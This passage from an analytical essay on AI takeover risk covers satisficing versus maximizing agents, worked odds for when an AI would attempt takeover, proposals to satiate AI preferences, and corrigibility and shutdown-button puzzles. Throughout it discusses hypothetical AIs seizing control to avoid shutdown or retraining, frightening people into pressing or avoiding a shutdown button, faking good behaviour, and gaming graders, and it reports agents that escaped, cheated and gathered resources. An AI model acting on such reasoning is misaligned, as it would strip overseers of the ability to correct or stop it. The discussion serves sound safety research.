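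It is true, as the argument claims, that if an AI has even one want that can never be satisfied, its wants as a whole can never be satisfied. But that doesn't mean the AI will act on that want, because doing so may put everything else it values at risk. Most people would like more money, but few rob banks to get it. Having many wants also gives an AI more to lose, and a takeover might frustrate some of them.

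The best example Yudkowsky and Soares give is a case where people had little to lose. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anybody wishes them harm. People also want land and timber, and chimpanzees can't make them give up anything they already have in return for the forest.

### How risk restrains a satisfied AI

Suppose an AI already has what it mainly wants, which is worth 10 to it, and that taking control of everything would add 0.1. If it tries and fails, it loses everything and ends with 0. Let q be the chance of failure. Trying is worth 10.1(1 − q) on average, and leaving things alone is worth 10, so the AI tries only if

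10.1(1 − q) > 10, which means q < 0.1/10.1, or about 1 percent.

An AI with a 95 percent chance of success would leave things alone, because trying would be worth only about 9.6. An AI that wanted the same things but had so far got only 2 of the 10 would try even with a 25 percent chance of success. Whether an AI has enough therefore greatly affects how it behaves while people can still stop it.

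The difference gets smaller as the AI gains power, which lowers q. Making the extra prize ten times smaller moves the threshold to about 0.1 percent but doesn't remove it. The AI can also wait until the odds are good enough, because it has most of what it wants in the meantime. Compared with a frustrated AI, a satisfied one would therefore make fewer of the early, clumsy attempts that would warn its developers.

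The calculation so far assumes that nobody will disturb an AI that leaves things alone. If it saw a 2 percent chance that people would shut it down or change its goals, leaving things alone would be worth only 9.8, and it would accept a failure risk of up to about 3 percent. It might then try to take control for security, even if the extra resources were worth nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a satisfied AI might see people as a threat because they could build a rival.

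On the other hand, when an AI has less to gain from taking control, a weaker dislike of doing so can outweigh the gain. Here a dislike worth just over 0.1 would be enough, even if success were certain.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which an AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes provably causes a catastrophe if it is capable enough, while simple or even random behaviour is safe. Under those conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

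### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) against relying on satisficing to keep an AI from always wanting more. His satisficer is content once its expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by probability, reaches a set level. A world containing an agent that maximizes the same utility has at least as much expected utility as a world containing an agent that only satisfices, because the maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. Turning into a maximizer is therefore a simple way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to reach its target.

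A commenter called BruceyB gave an example. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, and she enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, ten. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her average would be (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, short of her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine and get ten, for an average of 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

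Other readers thought the title claimed too much. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason either to change or to stay as it is. Some satisficers might also avoid grabbing power, because it would provoke opposition, and make modest requests that people are likely to grant. Another reader proposed building the stopping point into the utility function, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to Sally and she has no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong replied that this would make her a maximizer with bounded utility, which brings back the worry about endless checking.

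Armstrong's kind of satisficer can also be reckless. A one in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips yields ten paperclips on average, so an agent that accepts any plan expected to make at least nine could choose that gamble and almost certainly end up with none.

Yudkowsky and Soares make Armstrong's point about laziness in *Can we just make it lazy?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, writing that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." A very lazy person seems safe to be around until they see a chance to create a hard-working servant who will do everything for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same problem with quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the best one. Such an agent has no special reason to keep using that method when it improves itself or builds other agents.

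These arguments apply to an AI that doesn't care what its successors are like, but they are weaker for one that considers too much as bad as too little. If Sally wanted between eight and eleven paperclips and disliked any other number, she would have a good reason not to build a paperclip maximizer. *Aspiration-Based Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* studies agents of roughly this kind, whose goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target.

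Nobody trains commercial AI to pursue its goals only to a limited extent, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could do it reliably. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they predict that gradient descent would produce only a superficial restraint, which would fail as the AI grew and changed itself. They argue that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable plan than pushing it only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. They offer this as a lesson from past research, not as something they have shown, and people who don't already share their view of how minds work have little reason to be sure of it. Their commercial argument is easier to accept. Companies want AIs that persist with difficult work, and they would lose customers if they trained an AI to give up sooner.

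### Why people stop, and what models share

People stop eating sugar partly for physical reasons. Organisms have to keep many internal conditions within a narrow range, which biologists call homeostasis. As Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) explain in *BioBlue*, pushing such a quantity too far harms the thing the organism was regulating. Selection had a chance to build in a stopping point wherever excess did damage.

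A model learns when to stop pursuing something only if its training examples include cases of having too much of it. During training, the maze agent that hoarded useless keys never encountered a situation where collecting another key wasted time. Developers could add such situations to training, but they would have to know which quantity to watch.

Some rewards have a maximum. A program that passes all its tests gets full marks, and passing them again earns nothing more. A model that wanted full marks on its current task could therefore be satisfied, except that it might keep trying to make sure it had them. If it instead wanted as many marks as possible across all the tasks anyone might set, its goal would have no such limit.

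People also stop because they want other things. Someone who spent all day eating would have no time for friends or work, and economists find that people generally prefer a reasonable amount of several goods to an extreme amount of one. Language models may well have several competing drives too, but these restrain an AI only if they compete for something scarce. A person has one body and limited time, while an AI can run as thousands of copies and pursue several things at once, as Sable did during its night of study.

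Of the things that restrain people, models seem most likely to share habit and social norms. Human writing is full of moderate people, and a model that has learned to act as a decent character has learned how such a character behaves when it could go to excess. This restraint could survive an increase in the model's power, as long as the model keeps that character.

Fear of failure also keeps people's ambitions modest, but it would disappear if they became powerful enough to be confident of success. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that people rarely try to take over the world largely because extra resources matter less to them the more they have, so they prefer a safe salary to a small chance of everything. Yudkowsky and Soares have asked people who say they have no great ambitions whether they would accept a trustworthy genie's offer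 to wipe out malaria. The question suggests that many people leave the world alone because changing it is hard, though wanting to cure a disease is not much evidence of greed.

### Giving an AI what it wants

If a satisfied AI is safer than a frustrated one, developers could try to satisfy it. Alex Mallen proposes this in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), starting from an analogy with hunger. Selection made people care a great deal about food, which isn't a virtue but is compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can eat honestly. Similarly, an AI that wants high scores may be dangerous mainly because its developers have made cheating the best way to get them.

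Mallen suggests that developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that they can easily grant, such as a high score, unless they catch it undermining their control. If an AI wants reward but doesn't care whether the resulting update affects the model in use, the developers can compute the update and throw it away. The proposal doesn't cover a wish to influence the deployed model, to have power in the distant future or to cause harm, because these are harder to grant.

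To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI real choices on real tasks. It could take a guaranteed payment or, say, a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise, such as no payment. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, then pay that amount for every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

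Mallen uses Cotra's story to show how this might prevent a takeover. Magma's staff discover that Alex would not trade a guaranteed full reward for any option with more than a 1 percent risk of getting none. They give it the full reward, so Alex has no reason to rebel unless it is almost certain to win. An AI like this stays cooperative if all its unintended wants take few resources to satisfy and its chance of a successful takeover is below 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. At 90 percent confidence, the limit is about 89 percent.

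Mallen sets several conditions for this to work. Satisfying the AI must not make it much less useful or leave it driven by a more ambitious want. If an AI's motives were 90 percent a wish for reward and 10 percent a wish for power, fully satisfying the first would leave it pursuing only the second. He compares this to a government whose well-fed opponents have more time to organise a rebellion. The AI must also believe the offer, which may be difficult if its developers can edit its beliefs. Mallen doesn't expect satiation to restrain an AI that is far more powerful than humanity.

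People who commented on Mallen's draft disagreed most about whether satisfying a model's desire for reward would make it less useful. A model may keep debugging after its tenth failure only because it still wants the reward. But that desire may make it less helpful when no one can check its work or when it can get reward some other way. Mallen thinks the most important work for AIs, such as safety research, is hard for people to check, so a model that no longer needed to impress its graders might do it better. Developers can measure the effect on ordinary tasks, but training a satisfied model to work harder might also teach it to want more, which would undo the benefit.

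Mallen made little progress when he tried a rough version of his proposal on Claude Opus 4.6. He offered the model a choice between $50 for charity, with $5 more for a good answer to a question about the Stamp Act, and a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two trials, the model chose the charity and denied having hidden wants of this kind. In the other, it declined to choose. The denial may have been true, or the model may have thought that admitting to such wants would look bad. Mallen says that finding out what an AI wants is probably the biggest obstacle to his proposal.

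Thornley and MacAskill would change the wants as well as paying for them. They suggest training AIs so that resources have sharply diminishing value to them, for example with the utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The first few hundred dollars then provide nearly all the value there is, whatever the AI would spend the money on. Suppose such an AI sees a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe and a 51 percent chance that people will honour an offer of payment. It prefers the payment if 0.51 × u(w) is more than 0.5, which requires only about $394. Spread over time at a 10 percent discount rate, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe. Like Mallen's proposal, this one fails once the AI thinks rebellion more likely to succeed than people are to pay.

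### Evidence from current models

Pihlakas and Kuriakose directly tested whether language models stop pursuing a goal once they have enough. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, simple simulations lasting 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In one simulation, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly did this well, and waited when the level was too high. When they had to manage two quantities at once, they often began well and then drove one far past its target.

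In the most extreme run printed in the paper, GPT-4o mini had a target of 100 units and ended almost 11,000 above it. By then it was adding more than 300 units at a time, earning one point for each, while the penalty for the excess was about 110,000 points per step. In another simulation, the reward for each of two goods shrank as its total grew. For most of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all its effort into one good, even when another unit of the neglected good would have earned about seven times as much.

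This behavior probably isn't insatiable desire, though it looks like it, because the models were losing reward by it. Much of GPT-4o mini's runaway sequence rose in steps of five (15, 20, 25, 30 and so on), as if the model were continuing a number pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this self-imitation among their explanations, along with a tendency to fall back on maximizing when uncertain, and they don't claim to know which is right. They also report no overall failure rates. Their results show that a model can understand a limit and still exceed it, which matters for safety whatever the cause, but they reveal little about newer models' goals.

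Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a reward with a ceiling keeps an agent on its task. He gave small RL agents three artificial needs that grew over time, such as a need to see new places, and rewarded the agents for relieving them. The total reward an agent could collect this way in one episode was the level of need at the start minus the level at the end, so it could never exceed 0.75. Some agents had a button that reset their needs directly. One task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents learned it in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it.

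On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more than 0.75 by reaching the goal, and the best plan he found was to press the button once or twice and then do the task. The agents failed to learn this and kept acting almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 per press solved the problem. Although the agents were not greedy, their failure is a reason not to assume that a bounded reward is safe.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) is closer to Armstrong's worry about self-improvement. Six models repeatedly revised their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Claude always reached a version it stopped changing, while GPT-4o almost never did, and Grok-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to keep adding words. Settling on a prompt is very different from being content with limited power, but the variation between models suggests that training affects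 even this simple kind of stopping.

Other researchers have tried to train diminishing returns into models directly. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously between small gambles, then offered it gambles with astronomically high stakes. The model chose the safe option 2.45 percent of the time before training and 46 to 67 percent of the time afterwards, depending on the training method. The caution partly carried over, but even with the best method the model still gambled about a third of the time, and an AI that gambled on a takeover that often would not be safe.

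Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead taught four open models a written character that was "risk-averse, not timid", without showing them the test's format. When the researchers reworded the test or embedded the choice in a longer task, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose as intended 90 and 95 percent of the time, against 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the test's format. For the two Gemma models, training on the format worked as well or better. All four models also became more inclined toward immediate reward, which the researchers had not intended. The choices involved imaginary bank balances, so the results show only the models' stated choices.

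It isn't clear that current models have wants stable enough to be satiable or insatiable. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models' economic choices changed with how the options were presented. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that the preferences measured in a range of recent models did not become incentives that drove the models' behaviour, though the study did not cover the latest frontier models.

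The late version of o3 is a better subject, because its behaviour depended on what it thought its grader wanted. Researchers could train one copy on documents saying that the grader gives full marks whatever the model does. If that copy then kept its promises and stopped tailoring its work to what the grader likes, its desire for approval would seem satiable. If it kept looking for ways to please the grader or make its marks more secure, guaranteed full marks would probably not be enough to satisfy it.

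## Whether an imperfect goal would be a disaster

An AI whose goals differ slightly from the ones its makers intended might do people slight harm or enormous harm. Soares expects enormous harm. He made two claims about fitness in 2022, and the more debatable one was that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness the way people care about their genes.

People care about something close to fitness, since they love their children, and we might be content with an AI that loved something equally close to goodness. Soares replies that the best outcome by a given standard often lies at an extreme, and two standards that agree in ordinary cases can differ widely at the extremes. A powerful AI could reach those extremes. He imagines it getting what it wants out of the stars without producing any real fun, much as people use condoms to have sex without reproducing. Human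 protests probably wouldn't persuade it. People don't feel bound by what evolution "wanted", partly because evolution isn't coherent enough to want anything, and an AI might think the same about us.

### Near misses

Suppose a good life needs both friendship and novelty, and its value is the square root of their product. An AI has 100 units of effort and cares only about friendship. At first it has to put at least 10 units into novelty, because it can't produce friendship without some surprises. The value is then √(90 × 10) = 30, compared with 50 for an even split, and people find this AI decent but a little dull. Later it learns to produce friendship without surprises. It puts all 100 units into friendship, and the value falls to √(100 × 0) = 0, although its goal has not changed. This result depends on each good being worthless without the other. If the value were the sum of the two, neglecting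 novelty would not lower it.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, in which a superintelligence with every human value except a taste for novelty would repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right could almost certainly stop the AI before it acted. They use the example to argue that an AI that shared most of our values might still not give us most of what we value.

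A more modest hope is that an AI with strange goals would still care about people slightly. If it spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", people might do quite well. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up stray preferences from its reading, and suspect that doing so is a human quirk related to peer pressure. Even if an AI did come to care about people, its other preferences would distort that care. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that was fond of people might likewise change them in some ways. It might also interpret "free people getting what they want" badly. It could grant every request until somebody asked for the end of humanity, hold everyone to the values of the 2020s, or count worms as people and build a paradise for them.

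The list of bad interpretations shows that a vague fondness for people could go wrong, but not how likely that is. A model that has read a great deal of human writing has a good idea of which interpretation people intend. The argument about distortion is stronger because it doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding anyone. An AI could know exactly what people want and still prefer people who were slightly different.

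Carlsmith has reservations about the general theory, which he calls the fragility of value. The usual reasoning for it implies that small differences between two people, or between one person's younger and older selves, would also lead to a worthless future if either had unlimited power. He thinks nobody has worked the theory out rigorously. It also has exceptions, such as values mainly about preventing suffering and values that include some concern for what others want. He acknowledges, though, that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

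### Whether the argument proves too much

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), published the day Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that we can't predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, and that a powerful mind with unpredictable wants will kill us. Hanson replies that the same reasoning applies to our own descendants, whom culture and selection will change. If we divide them into a small group and a much larger one, the small group can't predict what the large one will want, so by this argument it should expect the large one to kill it. We would then have to prevent any large, changed population from existing.

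Some people told Hanson that AIs will change faster than our descendants, or that human desires are less malleable. He answered that culture also changes values fairly quickly and makes people quite malleable. He doubts that happiness is rare among possible minds, that training tells us nothing about what a mind will want, and that people can influence AIs only at the beginning. People might instead spend a long time responding to what AIs do and rewarding the behaviour they like.

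Readers of the essay disagreed about how predictable a mind's wants are. Falk Lieder argued that someone could have foreseen the human liking for sucralose and for sex with contraception, because any limited creature needs ways of detecting that it has achieved something useful, such as finding food, and these will also respond to new things that closely resemble the old ones. Developers could look for similar weaknesses in an AI. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning works for simple cases but would not have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries. Both seem right, which suggests that developers could anticipate an AI's crude mistakes better than its more elaborate interests.

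The best answer to Hanson is that human values usually change under the influence of people who already have human values. A commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, compared this to engine design. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to a blueprint would ruin it, but engineers can keep improving an engine because they choose changes that work. Similarly, people who value fun can raise children who value it too. Children also inherit brains much like their parents', which is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares call the "enormous reef of values" that people share without noticing.

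In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a future locked into 21st-century values would be dystopian, and that they would like humanity to create new kinds of minds one day. But they object to giving control to the first superintelligence that companies manage to build, because it would probably not care whether any other kind of mind got to exist.

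This answer works better for genes than for culture. Nobody designs most cultural change, and a society can drift a long way over a few centuries. Carlsmith accepts that if the theory makes worrying predictions about people, we should worry about people too. The answer also depends on AIs having little in common with us. Language models learn from human writing, so they may share some of what humans have in common, though not the brains or childhoods that produced it.

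Other people would welcome AIs as our descendants whatever the AIs chose to do. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano's view that this intuition comes from comparing AIs to the children we raise. That comparison assumes that AIs resemble our children, which is the point in dispute.

### An AI that follows instructions

Carlsmith published *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* in November 2025, shortly before he started work at Anthropic. He summarises the book's argument as follows. Training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives, and the world such an AI would most like is worthless to people. A superintelligence could bring about the world it most likes. Building one with current methods would therefore produce a world that is worthless to people.

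Carlsmith calls a drive strange if it doesn't follow human concepts. An AI that wanted only paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would not have a strange drive in this sense. He isn't sure that training will produce strange drives, because models learn human concepts early and most of their bad behaviour so far has had recognisable aims. But he finds the private reasoning of some models rather creepy, and thinks it quite plausible that their motives would look very odd if we understood them fully.

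Carlsmith denies that strange drives in an AI would necessarily doom us. They would if the AI were what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI that people trust to shape the whole future and that accepts no correction. Carlsmith grants that a sovereign's goals would have to be exactly right and that current methods can't achieve this, but he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build one. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take control from people, though it would use that control well.

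Carlsmith would rather build instruction-following AI, which does what people tell it within safe limits and doesn't go rogue even when it could. Its most important motives would be about its own actions rather than the state of the world. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't lie now, even if that means they will tell five lies later. Similarly, an instruction-following AI would check whether each action follows its instructions, so it would let people shut it down even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterward.

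Companies will also want AIs that work towards distant results, such as making money over ten years. Carlsmith accepts this, but he thinks an AI might pursue such a result simply because its instructions require it, while other copies pursue something else. Even if the AI also had an insatiable ambition of its own, its scruples and fear of failure might outweigh that ambition.

### Recognising cats

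Carlsmith compares this kind of AI with an image classifier, a program that identifies what a picture shows. Small changes to a picture can fool a classifier when they would not fool a person, so the program evidently doesn't recognise objects as we do. Yet classifiers are reliable enough to be useful, even on many pictures unlike those in their training. He thinks picking out the options that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions may be a similar task. If so, an AI could do it well enough even if its reasons were strange.

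An AI with strange drives is only guaranteed to behave oddly in some possible situation. For a disaster to happen, it would have to seize power in a dangerous situation that it actually encounters. Two honest people may disagree about whether some unusual statement is a lie, but we don't conclude that one of them will deceive us when it matters. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong goals lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong scruples lead to takeovers.

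He also distinguishes recognising a cat from producing the most catlike picture possible. Flaws in one's idea of a cat matter much more in the second task, because it requires searching for whatever scores highest on that idea. He hopes that an AI's scruples will work more like recognition. An honest person rules out the dishonest options and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, without trying to be as honest as possible.

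The comparison is weaker for an AI that makes plans, because a classifier doesn't go looking for pictures that will fool it. Suppose an AI rejects 9,999 of every 10,000 plans that it should reject on ethical grounds. If it thinks of one such plan a month, it will probably go for centuries without a mistake. If it thinks of a million while looking for the most profitable plan, it will fail to reject about 100, and one of those may well be more profitable than any honest plan.

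### The difficulties Carlsmith admits

This problem is called the nearest unblocked neighbour, and Carlsmith considers it one of the two main difficulties. If developers teach an AI not to lie, it may find a way to take control without lying. Forbidding one method after another won't work if the AI has very many methods to choose from. Carlsmith therefore thinks developers should also restrict what the AI is able to do.

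The other main difficulty is deciding how strong the scruples should be. A weak dislike of lying would not stop an AI from lying when the stakes were high. An absolute ban might leave it obsessed with the tiny chance that something it said could count as a lie, and two absolute bans might conflict. Carlsmith favours scruples of limited strength, which developers would have to balance against the AI's usefulness.

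An AI that refuses to lie might build another AI to lie for it, or its understanding of lying might shift as its picture of the world changed. If the AI were made unsure what people really want so that it would keep deferring to them, it would have a reason to find out by methods they would object to, such as scanning their brains.

These difficulties would remain even if the AI's concepts were entirely human. Strange drives would also make it harder to predict how an AI would apply its scruples in a new situation. One of these drives might develop into a long-term ambition, giving the AI a reason to fake good behaviour until it could act. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have solved either problem. He says relying on the refusals of powerful AIs with drives nobody understands would be extremely dangerous. He hopes AIs of intermediate ability, about as obedient as today's, could help researchers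 find a better way to build superintelligence.

### Where the disagreement remains

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Carlsmith that developers should aim for AIs that accept correction before aiming for sovereigns. They proposed the goal in 2014 and called such AIs corrigible. But in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, they argue that training for corrigibility would produce only a proxy for it, which would fail as the AI became more capable. They also think corrigibility conflicts with intelligence. Solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and an AI with a difficult task would see its developers' restrictions as obstacles.

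*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* describes a puzzle that supports this view. An AI should do its job until somebody presses a button and then shut down, without trying to influence whether anyone presses it. Suppose the job and the shutdown are each worth 10 points to the AI, so it has no preference between them. If a setback reduces the expected value of the job to 7, the AI gains by frightening somebody into pressing the button. If the job starts going better than expected, the AI gains by keeping people away from the button. Yudkowsky and Soares held workshops on the problem with several mathematicians, and nobody found a good solution.

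Carlsmith thinks research of this kind has concentrated too much on agents that always maximize the same measure of value. An agent that follows a rule about its present actions doesn't fit that description, so the failure to design a corrigible maximizer doesn't show that corrigible AI is impossible. A commenter on his essay replied that an AI planning a hard task would still see a possible order to stop as an obstacle. The commenter expects training that mainly rewards results to produce only superficial scruples. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Max Harms proposes removing the conflict by making deference to people an AI's only goal. Training would still have to instil that goal correctly.

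The puzzle also helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reports that an earlier draft of their book's website called the intuitions they gained from this work the real reason for their particularly strong confidence. If so, criticising the comparison with evolution won't change their minds much. Outsiders also can't easily check intuitions that came from years of failed attempts.

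The two sides also interpret today's models differently. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who treats a chatbot's alarming behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with strange drives would also be helpful most of the time, so the unusual cases matter more. For example, chatbots have encouraged users' delusions even though the same models, when asked, say that doing so is harmful. This argument is a good reason to discount everyday politeness, but a weaker reason to discount the good behaviour in unfamiliar situations that Carlsmith has in mind.

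Carlsmith wrote his essay before AI agents escaped in 2026. Those agents cheated on their tasks and gathered resources, which are recognisable aims, so they are not clear examples of strange drives. But the escapes still count against his hope that today's level of obedience will be enough, because an AI doesn't need strange motives to break out.

The two sides disagree most about how much an AI's first real chance to take over will differ from anything in its training. Carlsmith thinks developers could keep that difference small. But he agrees that if an AI could take over easily and in many different ways, the classic argument would apply even to one with ideal human scruples, because it could find a way that its scruples allowed.
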